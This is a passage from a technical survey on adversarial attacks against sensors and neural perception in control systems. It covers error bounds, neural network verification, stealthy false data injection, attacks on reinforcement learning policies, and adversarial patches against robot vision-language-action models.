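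Differentiating the inverse shows where the factor of 20 comes from. For a small change in the reading, the estimate moves by

(x + 3)(1 − x) × change in y

The multiplier is 4.0 at x = −0.95 and 0.2 at x = 0.95. Near the lower end, the sensor's reading hardly changes as the machine moves, so a small change in the reading looks like a large movement.

Suppose a controller holds the estimate at −0.95 while the attacker adds 0.1 to every reading. The machine is really at −1.35, far outside the safe set. If the controller instead holds the estimate at 0.95, the machine stays safe, between 0.926 and 0.966, whatever the attacker does within the budget. A fixed error bound has to be about 0.4 to cover both cases, which is twenty times larger than needed near the upper end. A bound chosen to suit the upper end would be too small to cover the error at the lower end.

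### Badly placed landmarks

With several sensors, the error an attacker can cause also depends on the geometry of the measurements. Suppose a vehicle calculates its position on a flat surface from its distances to two landmarks, and an attacker can change each distance by 5 centimetres. If the landmarks are 90 degrees apart as seen from the vehicle, the attacker can shift the calculated position by about 7 centimetres. If they are only 10 degrees apart, the attacker can shift it by about 57 centimetres by lengthening one distance and shortening the other. The shift is larger because moving sideways relative to the landmarks barely changes either distance, so small changes in the distances can correspond to a large sideways movement.

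*Fisher information* expresses how much a set of readings reveals about the state. Rober and colleagues use a version of it,

I(x) = JᵀJ / ε²

where J is a table of how fast each distance changes as the vehicle moves in each direction. The matrix I(x) has two eigenvalues, which measure the information in the best-measured direction and in the worst-measured one. Their ratio is the *condition number*. It is 1 for the two landmarks at right angles and about 130 for the two that are 10 degrees apart. A high number means that the vehicle's position is poorly determined in some direction, and geometry of this kind is called *poorly conditioned*.

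In the experiment with the circling vehicle, the four landmarks stood in either a square or a triangular layout. A network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons estimated the vehicle's position and velocity from the last three sets of distances. The attacker could change each distance by up to 0.05. The researchers ran 20 trajectories for each layout.

The triangular layout led to larger errors, especially in the top left and bottom right of the path, where the condition number was also high. Most of its landmarks lie along one diagonal, so the distances to them are largely redundant and give less information about movement across that diagonal.

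The researchers also used neural network verification to compute, for each position, a set containing every state the vehicle could be in given the altered distances. For the triangular layout, a map of these sets' sizes resembled the map of the condition number. This is a useful check because the Fisher analysis uses only the landmark positions, while verification uses the network's parameters and needs no formula for the sensor. The comparison covers only two layouts and one kind of network, and the paper compares the maps by eye. Still, the result suggests that verification could help find weak regions for cameras, for which nobody has a formula to calculate J.

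### How verification bounds the worst case

An attack found by projected gradient descent gives a lower bound on how far a perturbation within the budget can move the estimate. *Neural network verification* computes an upper bound that holds for every such perturbation. The worst case lies between the two.

Most networks consist of neurons that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace a negative result with zero. Take a network with one input y and two such neurons:

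first neuron = max(0, y + 1)

second neuron = max(0, 2y)

p̂ = first neuron − second neuron

The sensor reads 0, so the estimate is 1 metre. With a perturbation budget of 1, the reading y could be anywhere between −1 and 1. This network is small enough that we can check the estimate directly over that range. The estimate rises from 0 at y = −1 to 1 at y = 0, then falls back to 0 at y = 1, so it always lies between 0 and 1 metre.

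*Interval propagation* bounds the output without checking individual inputs, by carrying a smallest and a largest value through each step. Both neurons lie between 0 and 2, so it gives limits of 0 − 2 = −2 and 2 − 0 = 2 for their difference. These limits are correct but four times as far apart as they need to be, because the method doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same input. The first neuron reaches 2 only when y = 1, and then the second neuron is also 2.

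Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which keeps track of this dependence. It encloses each neuron between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. If the sum z that enters a neuron can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, then

a z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u (z − l) / (u − l)

for any slope a between 0 and 1. A neuron whose sum can't change sign needs no approximation. The first neuron in the example is of this kind and equals y + 1. For the second, z = 2y, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is y + 1 and the lower line is 2ay. Subtracting gives

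p̂ ≥ (y + 1) − (y + 1) = 0

p̂ ≤ (y + 1) − 2ay

CROWN sets the slope a to 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise. Here a is 1, so the upper limit becomes 1 − y, which is at most 2. CROWN narrows the range from between −2 and 2 to between 0 and 2. With a = 1/2, the upper limit would be exactly 1, the true maximum. Later versions of CROWN search for the best slopes.

In a network with many layers, CROWN works backwards from the output. At each layer it replaces every neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight that follows, until only a weighted sum of the pixels remains. The attacker's best perturbation is hard to find for the real network, but the worst case for this sum is easy to calculate. As at the start of this section, it is the value at the unaltered image plus the budget times the sum of the absolute weights.

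### Why the limits are loose

The upper line lies above the true neuron by as much as −ul / (u − l), which is 1 in the example. A larger budget widens the range from l to u, which increases this gap and means that more neurons have inputs that can change sign and need approximating. The gaps in one layer also widen the ranges in the next, so in a deep network the computed limit can be far above any error an attacker could cause. The limit is still valid, but an error bound that is too large can leave a safety filter with no control input to permit.

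Better lines can tighten the bounds only so far. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds that a large class of such methods could ever reach. Even these bounds did little to close the gap between what attacks achieved and what verifiers could prove. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcame this limit with a tighter enclosure for each neuron.

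Exact answers can be computed, but the general problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow very quickly with the size of the network. An exact tool called Reluplex could take several hours on a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons, while CROWN needed about a minute for more than 10,000 neurons. The usual compromise is *branch and bound*, which splits a case in two whenever the limits are too loose. One half might treat a neuron's sum as negative and the other as positive. In the example, splitting at y = 0 leaves nothing to approximate and gives the exact range of 0 to 1, but each further split can double the number of cases.

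Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a tool combining CROWN with optimised slopes and branch and bound came first among 13 tools. They still describe neural network verification as an open problem. They also note that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every result, so an answer very close to a limit can change with the software that runs the network.

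Verification bounds how far an attacker can move the estimate, but not how wrong the estimate already was, so a bound on the total error under attack must also include the nominal error. The verified bound holds only for the image or set of images used to compute it. For the one-line sensor, it would be about 0.4 at one end and 0.02 at the other. Because the bound varies this way, Rober and colleagues recompute it for every image while the aircraft is moving.

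## How an attack changes the error over time in the loop

Small changes can add up over time, as in the attack on the collision warning system, because the estimator carries past errors forward. How large the resulting error gets depends mainly on how the machine behaves without measurements to correct the estimate. Stafström and colleagues analyse this for linear *plants* (a plant is the machine being controlled).

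### The error equation with and without an attacker

The estimator in their analysis is an *observer*, a simulation of the plant that runs alongside it and uses the measurements to correct itself. The plant and the observer follow

rate of change of x = A x + B u + w

y = C x + v

rate of change of x̂ = A x̂ + B u + K r

A describes how the state changes by itself, B describes the effect of the control input, and C describes what the sensors measure. The disturbance w affects the plant's motion, the noise v affects its sensors, and both have known limits. The innovation r is y − C x̂, the difference between the actual and expected measurements. The *observer gain* K determines how strongly r changes the observer's estimate. A Kalman filter is an observer with a particular choice of K.

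Subtracting the first line from the third gives the rate at which the estimation error e = x̂ − x changes:

rate of change of e = A e + K r − w

The control input has cancelled out, because the observer knows it. Without an attack, the innovation is v − C e, so it contains the error with a minus sign. Substituting this gives

rate of change of e = (A − KC) e + K v − w

The term −KCe is the correction from the measurements. Engineers choose K so that errors decay quickly under A − KC, even if they would decay slowly or not at all under A.

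An attacker who can replace the measurements can set the innovation to any value a below the alarm threshold. The equation becomes

rate of change of e = A e + K a − w

The innovation no longer depends on the error, so it cannot correct the error. Whether the error shrinks, persists or grows by itself now depends only on A.

### A boat with one speed sensor

A boat with invented numbers shows how much this matters. When its engine is off, the boat loses speed at a rate of 0.2 times its current speed per second. Waves can speed it up or slow it down by at most 0.5 metres per second each second, and its speed sensor is wrong by at most 0.5 metres per second. The observer gain is 1. Without an attack, the error in the estimated speed follows

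rate of change of e = −1.2 e + v − w

The waves and the noise together contribute at most 1, so the error can't grow beyond the point where 1.2 e equals 1. The nominal error bound is therefore 1/1.2, or 0.83 metres per second. The innovation v − e is then at most 0.5 + 0.83 = 1.33, so an alarm threshold of 1.33 never causes a false alarm.

Under attack, the equation is

rate of change of e = −0.2 e + a − w

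The attacker and the waves together can contribute 1.33 + 0.5 = 1.83, and the error can grow until 0.2 e equals 1.83. The attacked error bound is therefore 1.83/0.2, or 9.17 metres per second, 11 times the nominal bound. Most of the increase comes from losing the correction, which lowers the rate at which errors die out from 1.2 to 0.2. The remaining 0.2 comes from the water, which slows the real boat and the simulated one by the same rule and so shrinks the difference between their speeds.

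If the attacker holds the innovation at 1.33 and there are no waves, the error exceeds the nominal bound of 0.83 after about two thirds of a second and reaches 5.8 after 10 seconds. The error can exceed the bound even if the attacker keeps the innovation at zero by making every false reading match the observer's prediction. The observer then gets no information about the waves, which alone can cause an error of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

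### A safety filter with each of the two bounds

Stafström and colleagues analyzed a plant with two state variables. The first decays at a rate of 0.2 and is driven by the second, which decays at a rate of 1 and responds to the control input. No disturbance or noise exceeds 0.5, and the observer is a Kalman filter. The nominal error bound is 1.22, the threshold that avoids false alarms is 1.72, and the error bound under attack is 19.37. Disturbances account for about 5 of the 19.37, and the attacker accounts for the rest.

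The plant is safe as long as its two state variables add up to no more than zero. Their sum starts at −2, and the controller's proposed constant input would raise it to 6. A robust barrier filter, which includes a margin for estimation error, is supposed to prevent this.

With a margin based on the nominal bound of 1.22, the filter kept the plant safe when there was no attack. An attack that shifted the estimate towards the inside of the safe set effectively disabled the filter, and the plant reached the unsafe state that the controller had proposed. The simulated disturbances were random, so the attack did not need worst-case disturbances to succeed. With a margin based on 19.37, the plant stayed safe with and without the attack.

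Both state variables could be wrong by the full bound at once, so a filter that allows for this has to keep their estimated sum about 39 below the limit. That margin is almost sixteen times the 2.4 needed for the nominal bound, and many machines don't have that much room.

### When the nominal bound is enough

The paper calls a system *attack-robust* if the error under attack stays within the largest error possible in normal operation. A filter that uses the nominal bound is then safe under attack as well. To test for this, engineers can compute *peak gains*. A peak gain is the largest output that an input can cause if it never exceeds 1. The system is attack-robust if

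G₁ × (disturbance limit) + G₂ × (alarm threshold) ≤ G₃ × (disturbance limit)

where G₁ and G₂ are the peak gains from the disturbances and from the attacker's innovation to the error under attack, and G₃ is the peak gain from the disturbances to the error in normal operation. The test needs only the plant, the observer gain and the threshold, so engineers can run it before deployment without guessing the attacker's strategy.

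For the two-state plant, the gains are 9.97, 8.36 and 2.44. The first term on the left side of the condition is 9.97 × 0.5, or about 5. This already exceeds the right side, which is 1.22, so no threshold would satisfy the condition. The condition fails in the same way for the boat, where the left side is 2.5 before the attack adds anything.

If the threshold is high enough to avoid all false alarms, the attacked bound is at least as large as the nominal bound. The two are equal only if the disturbance that causes the largest error also causes the largest innovation, which Stafström and colleagues describe as unnatural. The boat does not meet this condition. When its error reaches its normal maximum of 0.83, the innovation is −0.33, which pulls the estimate back. If the sensor noise then switches sign, the innovation reaches its largest size, −1.33, and pulls the estimate back harder. An attacker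 can hold the innovation at that size in the opposite direction.

For a one-variable plant that decays at rate λ, the algebra gives a simple result when the threshold is just high enough to avoid false alarms:

attacked bound = nominal bound × (1 + 2K/λ)

The two are equal only when K is zero, meaning the observer does not use its sensor readings. To do better, engineers have to lower the threshold and accept some false alarms. Even that may not be enough, as the boat and the two-state plant show.

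### Choosing the observer and the threshold

Engineers can still reduce the attacked bound by choosing a smaller observer gain. The attacker acts through the gain, but so do the honest measurements. For the boat, with the threshold always just high enough to avoid false alarms, the trade-off looks like this:

| Observer gain K | Nominal bound | Alarm threshold | Attacked bound |
|---|---|---|---|
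| 0 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.83 | 2.33 | 3.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.57 | 6.43 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 9.17 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 14.32 |

Raising the gain from 1 to 2 improves the nominal bound by only 0.15 but adds more than 5 to the attacked bound. A designer who tunes the observer only for ordinary noise would not notice this increase.

For larger plants, Stafström and colleagues find the gain by an optimisation that reduces both bounds, with a weight β on the attacked bound. On 100 randomly generated stable plants, this gain brought the attacked bound closer to the nominal bound than a Kalman filter did, although the nominal bound was usually larger than the Kalman filter's. Increasing β lowered the attacked bound further.

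*Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) instead chooses the gain to make attacks easier to detect. Among attacks that do at least a given amount of harm, it makes the least detectable one as easy to detect as possible. The Kalman filter is the best choice at the moment the attack starts, whichever sensors the attacker controls. One step later, and in the long run, the best gain has to be approximated numerically. A Kalman filter can therefore be the best choice for detecting the start of an attack but a poor one for limiting the damage afterwards.

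Lowering the threshold also helps, because the attacked bound falls linearly with it. For the boat with a gain of 1, the attacked bound is 2.5 + 5 × threshold, so cutting the threshold from 1.33 to 1 reduces the bound from 9.17 to 7.5. This can add few false alarms, because the innovation reaches its maximum only when all the disturbances are at full strength in a particular pattern, which random noise rarely produces. Stafström and colleagues simulated 1,000 random plants for 100 seconds each without an attack, and found that in many cases the threshold could drop to 75% of the no-false-alarm level without significantly more alarms. Their observers also had a lower median false-alarm rate than Kalman filters.

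The bound on the error under attack is fairly tight. For 1,000 random plants with the new observer, it was never more than 1.44 times the largest error an attack could cause, and for 90% of them it was at most 1.07 times that error. Most of the sixteenfold margin in the earlier example is therefore probably error an attack could cause rather than looseness in the bound, although that plant used a Kalman filter instead of the new observer.

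### Plants that don't settle by themselves

The attacked bound exists for the boat because drag reduces the error even without honest measurements. Many machines have nothing that plays this role. Suppose that instead of losing speed at a rate of 0.2, the plant keeps whatever value it has, or moves away from zero at a rate of 0.2. With an observer gain of 1 and the same limits on noise, the thresholds that avoid false alarms are 1.5 and 1.75. If the attacker holds the innovation at the threshold and there are no disturbances, the error grows as follows:

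| Plant without control | Error after 10 seconds | Error after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Returns towards zero at rate 0.2 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Keeps its value | 15 | 45 |
| Moves away from zero at rate 0.2 | 56 | about 3,500 |

In normal operation, the observer works well for all three plants, with nominal bounds of 0.83, 1 and 1.25. But the second and third plants have no error bound under attack, and the designer can't tell this from the nominal bounds. Stafström and colleagues prove that a system can be attack-robust only if every pattern of motion in A dies out by itself. A better controller that acts on the estimate doesn't change this, because the control input cancels out of the error equation.

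Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for an attacker to destabilise a loop with a Kalman filter without setting off its failure detector. Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, point out a result from later work on linear plants with bounded noise: an attacker who controls all the sensors can make the error grow without limit exactly when the plant is unstable. In a stable plant like the boat, the error can still become large, but not unlimited.

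Sui, Mo and colleagues worked out the condition for linear systems in which the attacker may control only some sensors or may also inject control inputs (*The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks*, 2020). They also proved that if an attack keeps the innovation close to normal, the plant's state stays bounded if and only if the estimation error does. The controller keeps the estimate near its target, and the true state is the estimate minus the error, so if the error grows without bound, the state does too.

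The condition includes plants whose state neither grows nor decays on its own. Vehicles are often of this kind, including the taxiing aircraft. A vehicle that drifts out of its lane doesn't return without steering, and a small heading error adds to its sideways position for as long as it lasts. An observer and an innovation alarm would smooth the aircraft's estimates, but an attacker who controls the camera could still make the error arbitrarily large.

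Lowering the alarm threshold delays a large error but doesn't prevent it. Sui and colleagues point out that an attacker can scale down the attack until the change in the innovation is as small as desired, and the error still grows without limit. In the third plant in the table, an attack at the threshold of 1.75 takes 12.6 seconds to cause an error of 100, and halving the threshold adds just over 3 seconds.

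As one remedy, Stafström and colleagues suggest a local controller that stabilises the plant using its true state. The remaining system then settles by itself, but the local controller needs measurements that the attacker can't alter. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* likewise restricts its analysis to systems where the uncompromised sensors are enough to keep the error bounded.

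### What it means for an attack to be undetected

All the attacks so far stayed below one particular alarm threshold, so a different detector might catch them. In normal operation, for example, the boat's innovation can reach 1.33 only briefly, and its long-run average can't exceed 0.5. A detector that also checked the average would catch an attacker who held the innovation at 1.33. It would still miss a steady innovation of 0.5, which can cause an error of 5 metres per second if the waves favour the attacker.

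Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Perception-Based Controllers Against Attacks*, ask instead which attacks would escape every possible detector. A detector's *false-alarm rate* is the probability that it raises an alarm when there is no attack, and its *detection rate* is the probability that it raises one during an attack. The two rates are equal for a detector that ignores the measurements and guesses at random. An attack is *strictly stealthy* if no detector can do better than random guessing at any time, however much of the history it uses.

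Few attacks are this perfect, so they also define a weaker version. An attack is stealthy to within η (they write ε, which stands for the attack budget here) if, at every time and for every detector,

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + η

With η = 0.01, a detector that raises false alarms 5% of the time would raise an alarm at most 6% of the time under attack. No detector's alarm rate can rise by more than η under attack if the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the observations under attack from normal observations is at most log(1/(1 − η²)), which is about 0.0001 for η = 0.01. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when the two are identical.

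Under some earlier definitions, this divergence could grow steadily with time, so a detector would eventually notice the attack. Here the limit on it stays the same however long the attack lasts, which makes the results more worrying.

Sui and colleagues cite a real attack that was hidden behind normal-looking data. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, replaced the measurements from industrial centrifuges with normal ones while it destroyed the machines. It also changed the control inputs, so it was not only a sensor attack.

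### Undetected attacks on neural perception

Khazraei and colleagues extended the analysis from linear equations to systems with a camera and a neural network. The plant may be nonlinear, and the controller may be a single network that takes in images and other sensor readings. Their attacker can replace the camera's image with one from a different state and falsify the other sensor readings to match.

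They prove that an attack can drive the plant far from its operating point while remaining stealthy to within some η if, along with some technical limits on curvature and noise, two main conditions hold:

- The plant without control is unstable. From some starting deviation, its state grows without limit, even when a bounded disturbance acts on it.
- The closed loop is exponentially stable without an attack. In the absence of noise, any deviation within some region around the operating point shrinks at least as fast as M × ρᵗ, where t counts the steps, M is a constant and ρ is below 1.

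The first condition holds for any machine that has to balance. Every designer wants the second, because without it the machine would eventually fail even if nobody attacked it. A large share of the machines that need feedback control meet both conditions.

The theorem states that such attacks exist for an attacker who fully knows the plant's dynamics. It gives no method for producing a convincing image. The reasoning is similar to that of the linear case. The false observations describe a machine behaving normally, and the controller keeps that imaginary machine near its target. The controller no longer corrects the real machine's errors, so the real machine's instability drives it away from the target.

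This also explains the surprising finding that a loop that converges faster can be easier to attack without detection. When the attack starts, the false observations differ slightly from what the sensors would have shown, and a detector could use that difference as evidence. The controller removes the false deviation as it would any other. In the proof, the total evidence depends on the sum of the squared differences over time. If the difference starts at g and shrinks by 10% per step, the sum is about 5.3 g². If it shrinks by half per step, the sum is only 1.3 g². An unstable plant that diverges faster also helps the attacker, because the attack needs to stay hidden for less time.

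The proof shows that the conditions for an undetected attack are easier to meet when the loop converges quickly. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails them may still be vulnerable, and the result is not a reason to build slower loops. In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, the longer version of the paper, Khazraei and colleagues add that the effect disappears when both the plant and the controller are linear, because the existence of such attacks then doesn't depend on the controller's design. They expect a plant that is stable without control to be better protected, but leave the proof to others.

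Khazraei and Pajic found that if the closed loop, including the estimator, is stable in a similar sense, the estimates under attack converge to those the machine would have produced without the attack. This makes such attacks even harder to notice, because an operator who watches the estimated position would see nothing unusual.

### The pendulum and the car

Khazraei and colleagues tested their results in two simulations. In the first, one network learned from 500 images to estimate the angle of an upside-down pendulum, and a second learned to balance it using images and its measured turning speed. The detector compared both kinds of observation with the predictions of an extended Kalman filter, which is a Kalman filter adapted for nonlinear plants. The attack made the pendulum fall away from upright while the detector's signal stayed at its normal level. The attack was easier to detect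 when the attacker's knowledge of the pendulum's state was less accurate.

In the second, a car drove at a constant 25 metres per second and had to stay in its lane using a camera and a direct measurement of its heading. It was monitored by two common detectors, one that tests each innovation and one that adds up small deviations over time, both set to a false-alarm rate of 5%. The attack pushed the car off to the left or right, and over 1,000 runs the average number of alarms was the same as before the attack.

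A car's sideways position doesn't settle by itself, although the car doesn't fall over like a pendulum. At 25 metres per second, a heading error of 0.001 radians moves the car 2.5 centimetres sideways every second, or 75 centimetres in half a minute. The noise in the simulated heading sensor was typically ten times as large as this heading error, so a single reading would be of very little use for detecting it.

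These simulations are good evidence that the attacks work against the detectors tested, but weaker evidence for the theorem. For the pendulum, the main theorem requires a certain sum to be below 0.057, but with the constants the paper lists, one term alone is at least 0.066. For the car, the listed constants give a sum of about 0.032, right at the limit, rather than the 0.0106 the paper states. A second theorem drops this requirement but gives a weaker guarantee that the attack stays undetected. The attacker also had to falsify the pendulum's speed and the car's heading along with the images, which takes more access than altering a camera.

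### When small gains keep everything bounded

An older line of work starts from the opposite side and asks when an attacker can't make the signals grow without limit. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* begins with a standard condition from control theory, the *small-gain condition*. The attacker may change every measurement at every step, forever, but only by a limited amount. The network's gain is the largest ratio of its output to its input, and the plant's gain is a peak gain as defined above. For a stable plant with a known model, all signals stay bounded if

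(gain of the network) × (gain of the plant) < 1

provided that the resulting bound lies within the range of measurements where the network's gain is valid. A change that travels once around the loop then comes back smaller, so repeated trips add up to a finite total.

The boat shows how this works. An engine input of at most 1 can bring it to a speed of at most 1/0.2 = 5, so the plant's gain is 5. Suppose a network should hold the boat still and has a gain of 0.1, there are no waves, and the attacker can change each speed reading by 0.5. The product of the gains is 0.5, and the speed is at most 0.5 times the reading:

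speed ≤ 0.5 × (speed + 0.5)

so the speed can't exceed 0.5 metres per second. The real limit is lower. If the network always brakes in proportion to the reading, the speed stays below 0.17. The condition uses only the size of the network's output, so it ignores that the output slows the boat down. With a gain of 0.3, the product is 1.5 and the condition gives no bound, even though the speed would stay below 0.3.

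The paper improves on this with neural network verification. Its program looks for a range of measurements that the plant never leaves, whatever the attacker adds within the budget. If the current measurements are in the range, the verified limits on the network's output ensure that the next ones are too. For an unstable plant, the program first splits off a linear part of the network that stabilises the plant, then analyses the rest. The method also works when the network's output jumps between fixed levels, where methods based on slopes don't work.

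The test used a linear model of a cart and pole. A network balanced the pole while an attacker altered the measured angle. The small-gain condition gave no guarantee for changes above 0.014 degrees. The improved method guaranteed that the pole would tilt by no more than 0.7 degrees for changes 5.3 times as large. The comparison favoured the small-gain condition, because the network gain it used was estimated by sampling and may have been too low.

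A proof that the tilt stays bounded does not show that the machine is safe, however. The machine is safe only if the computed limits on its state, measurements and control input all lie within the required ones. In a million steps with random changes of up to 0.07 degrees, the pole never tilted by more than 0.073 degrees. An attack limited to changes of the same size excited the loop's natural resonance and tilted the pole by 0.44 degrees, 29 standard deviations from the average in the random test. The pole still stays within the proved limit of 0.7 degrees, so the guarantee is valid for a designer who can accept that much tilt. If the tilt must stay within 0.4 degrees, an attacker can make the system unsafe even though the tilt is bounded.

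The proof covers an unstable plant, for which Stafström and colleagues show that the estimation error has no bound under attack. The two results are compatible because they limit the attacker differently. In the older paper, each altered measurement must stay close to the true one, so the observer still gets most of the correction that the true measurement would give. In the newer one, the altered measurement must stay close only to the observer's prediction, which may already be far from the truth. If the boat's attacker could change each reading by at most 1.33 from its usual noisy value, the bound on the error would be (1 + 1.33)/1.2, or 1.94 metres per second. When the same 1.33 limits the distance from the prediction, the bound is 9.17 metres per second. An alarm based on the innovation can limit only the distance from the prediction, because it has no access to the true reading.

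## Attacks on controllers that have no separate state estimate

An end-to-end policy maps an image directly to a control input without estimating the state, so engineers have no estimation error to calibrate. A limit such as "the position error is at most 1 metre" then has no meaning, and a safety proof that assumes such a limit doesn't apply, even when nobody is attacking the machine.

### Errors in the action

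The policy does produce an *action*, the usual name for the control input in work on learned policies. The *action error* is the difference between the action a policy chooses from an altered observation and the action it would have chosen from the unaltered one in the same state. This error is zero without an attacker, however badly the policy behaves, so it measures only the change the attacker causes in the action.

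The difference from the correct action is an unreliable measure of error, because often more than one action is correct. For example, a robot arm can move around a cup on the left or on the right. Those two actions are far apart, and an action halfway between them would make the arm hit the cup.

For the taxiing aircraft, we can translate one kind of error into the other. If an attack would have shifted the estimates by e_p metres and e_θ degrees, it changes the steering of Julian and colleagues' merged network by

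0.74 e_p + 0.44 e_θ

degrees. Errors of 3 metres and −5 degrees almost cancel, so they hardly affect the steering. If the attacker keeps the steering wrong by 7.4 degrees in one direction, the aircraft settles 10 metres from the centreline, at the runway's edge, because there the policy's own correction of 0.74 × 10 degrees cancels the attacker's contribution. A limit somewhat below 7.4 degrees on the action error could therefore replace the limits in metres and degrees.

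For a network this small, verification software can compute how far an attacker with a given budget can move the steering. A safety proof also needs the policy to be safe on unaltered images. The robust barrier function of Nanayakkara and colleagues tolerates a control input that is wrong by up to δ for any reason, but it assumes a controller that satisfies the barrier condition at every true state. To check this for an end-to-end policy, an engineer must know which images each state can produce. Surrogates for the camera only partly solve that problem.

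### A tolerance for disagreement between actions

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound on how much a policy's actions disagree with one another. The attacker can put any pattern on a patch that fits inside a square of known size in each camera's image. The defence uses a set of masks that each blank out one region, chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is.

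The policy first computes an action from the image with one mask applied. The software then adds each mask in turn as a second one, and the policy recomputes the action each time. If no second mask changes the action by more than a tolerance, the robot carries out the original action. Otherwise the software starts again with a different first mask. One of the second masks must have hidden the patch, and that doubly masked image is the same as it would have been without an attack. An accepted action is therefore within the tolerance of one that the patch could not have influenced.

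The tolerance comes from conformal prediction on clean *episodes*, which are complete attempts at a task. Each episode's score is the smallest tolerance at which all of its decisions would have passed. If new clean episodes resemble the old ones, all of a new episode's decisions pass with a chosen probability, such as 95%. An attacker violates this assumption, but the guarantee against the patch doesn't depend on it, whereas conformal bounds on the state error do.

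An accepted action is guaranteed to be close to what the policy would do with part of its view masked, but this doesn't guarantee safety, because that action could be a poor one. Lu and colleagues' proof that the robot completes its task also assumes that it would do so with masked images. With 10 masks, one decision can take up to 111 runs of the network. If no action passes the check, the robot receives one without a guarantee. An attacker who can't get a harmful action accepted may still be able to cause this by preventing any action from passing.

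### The first attacks on learned policies

Attacks on end-to-end policies came long before such guarantees. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to attack fully trained reinforcement learning policies. They tested policies for four Atari games, trained with three different methods. Each policy took in the last four frames as 28,224 grey values between 0 and 1, which the researchers altered with the fast gradient sign method. In many cases, a perturbation budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more.

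An ordinary digital image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so saving the altered frames as images would remove this attack through rounding. The attacker would have to change the numbers inside the software. A version that concentrated the same total change in a few pixels did more harm, for example by drawing a false ball in the game Pong, and changes that large would survive rounding. Attacks designed against one policy also harmed other policies trained for the same game, though less.

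An attacker can make a controller perform badly without altering its observations. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), the attacker controls a second simulated robot, whose movements give the victim genuine observations that make it play badly. A limit on changes to the observations does not protect against this attack.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models the problem formally by adding an adversary to the *Markov decision process*. In a Markov decision process, a machine in state s chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and the action. The adversary shows the policy a false state from a permitted set around s. The policy chooses its action based on the false state, but the next state still depends on the true one. Earlier work on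 robust reinforcement learning had mostly let the adversary change the world itself, for example by changing a robot's mass.

When an attacker alters the observations, some control problems provably have no policy that is best from every state. In a three-state example, the policy that is best without an attacker receives no reward under attack. A policy that acts at random still receives some reward, because its choices don't depend on what it observes.

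They also proved a bound that uses action errors. A policy's *value* is its expected total reward, with a reward one step later counting for γ times as much as an immediate one. An attack can lower the value by at most

2 × (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) × (largest reward) × (largest change in the action probabilities)

The last factor is 0 if no permitted false state affects the policy's choices, and 1 if some false state makes the policy choose actions it would never otherwise take. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the rest of the product is about 19,800. Values then lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower the value by more than 200, and the bound is informative only if the attacker can change the action probabilities by less than about 1%. The bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee, but it gives a reason to train policies to keep action errors small.

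Zhang, Chen and colleagues did this by adding a training penalty for the largest change in the action that they calculated an attacker could cause. For a simulated humanoid robot, the reward under the most damaging of five attacks rose from 884 to 6,074, and the reward without an attack rose from 5,271 to 6,624. The gain under attack was smaller for a one-legged hopping robot, from 733 to 1,403, well below the more than 3,000 it earned without an attack. When the hopper was simply trained on attacked observations, it earned at most 174 even without an attack.

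The same experiments show how much a result depends on the attack. A simulated two-legged walker earned a reward of 4,620 normally, 4,480 with random noise and 4,589 under an older attack. One of the new attacks cut the reward to 914 under the same limit on changes to the observations.

Later, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trained policies against an adversary that also learns. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) instead detected altered observations and cleaned them up. This method did about as well as the best adversarial training, without running the machine under attack during training.

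### Noise and attacks on robots that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a plain-language instruction, and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually start from a large network trained on pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks.

Most studies of attacks on these models report how often the robot completes its task. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, a run counts as a failure if the robot hasn't finished within a fixed number of steps. A robot that freezes therefore fails even if it does no harm, and one that hits something can still succeed if it finishes in time. The failure rates below measure how badly an attack disrupts the robot, but not how often the robot leaves a safe set, because none of these experiments defines one.

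Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, separated the effect of an attack from that of noise. They ran three models on 40 LIBERO tasks, 50 times per task and with three random seeds, under three conditions. The images were clean, contained a patch of random noise, or contained an adversarial patch of the same size. Each patch covered about 5% of the image. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the failure rates were:

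| Model | Clean images | Random-noise patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

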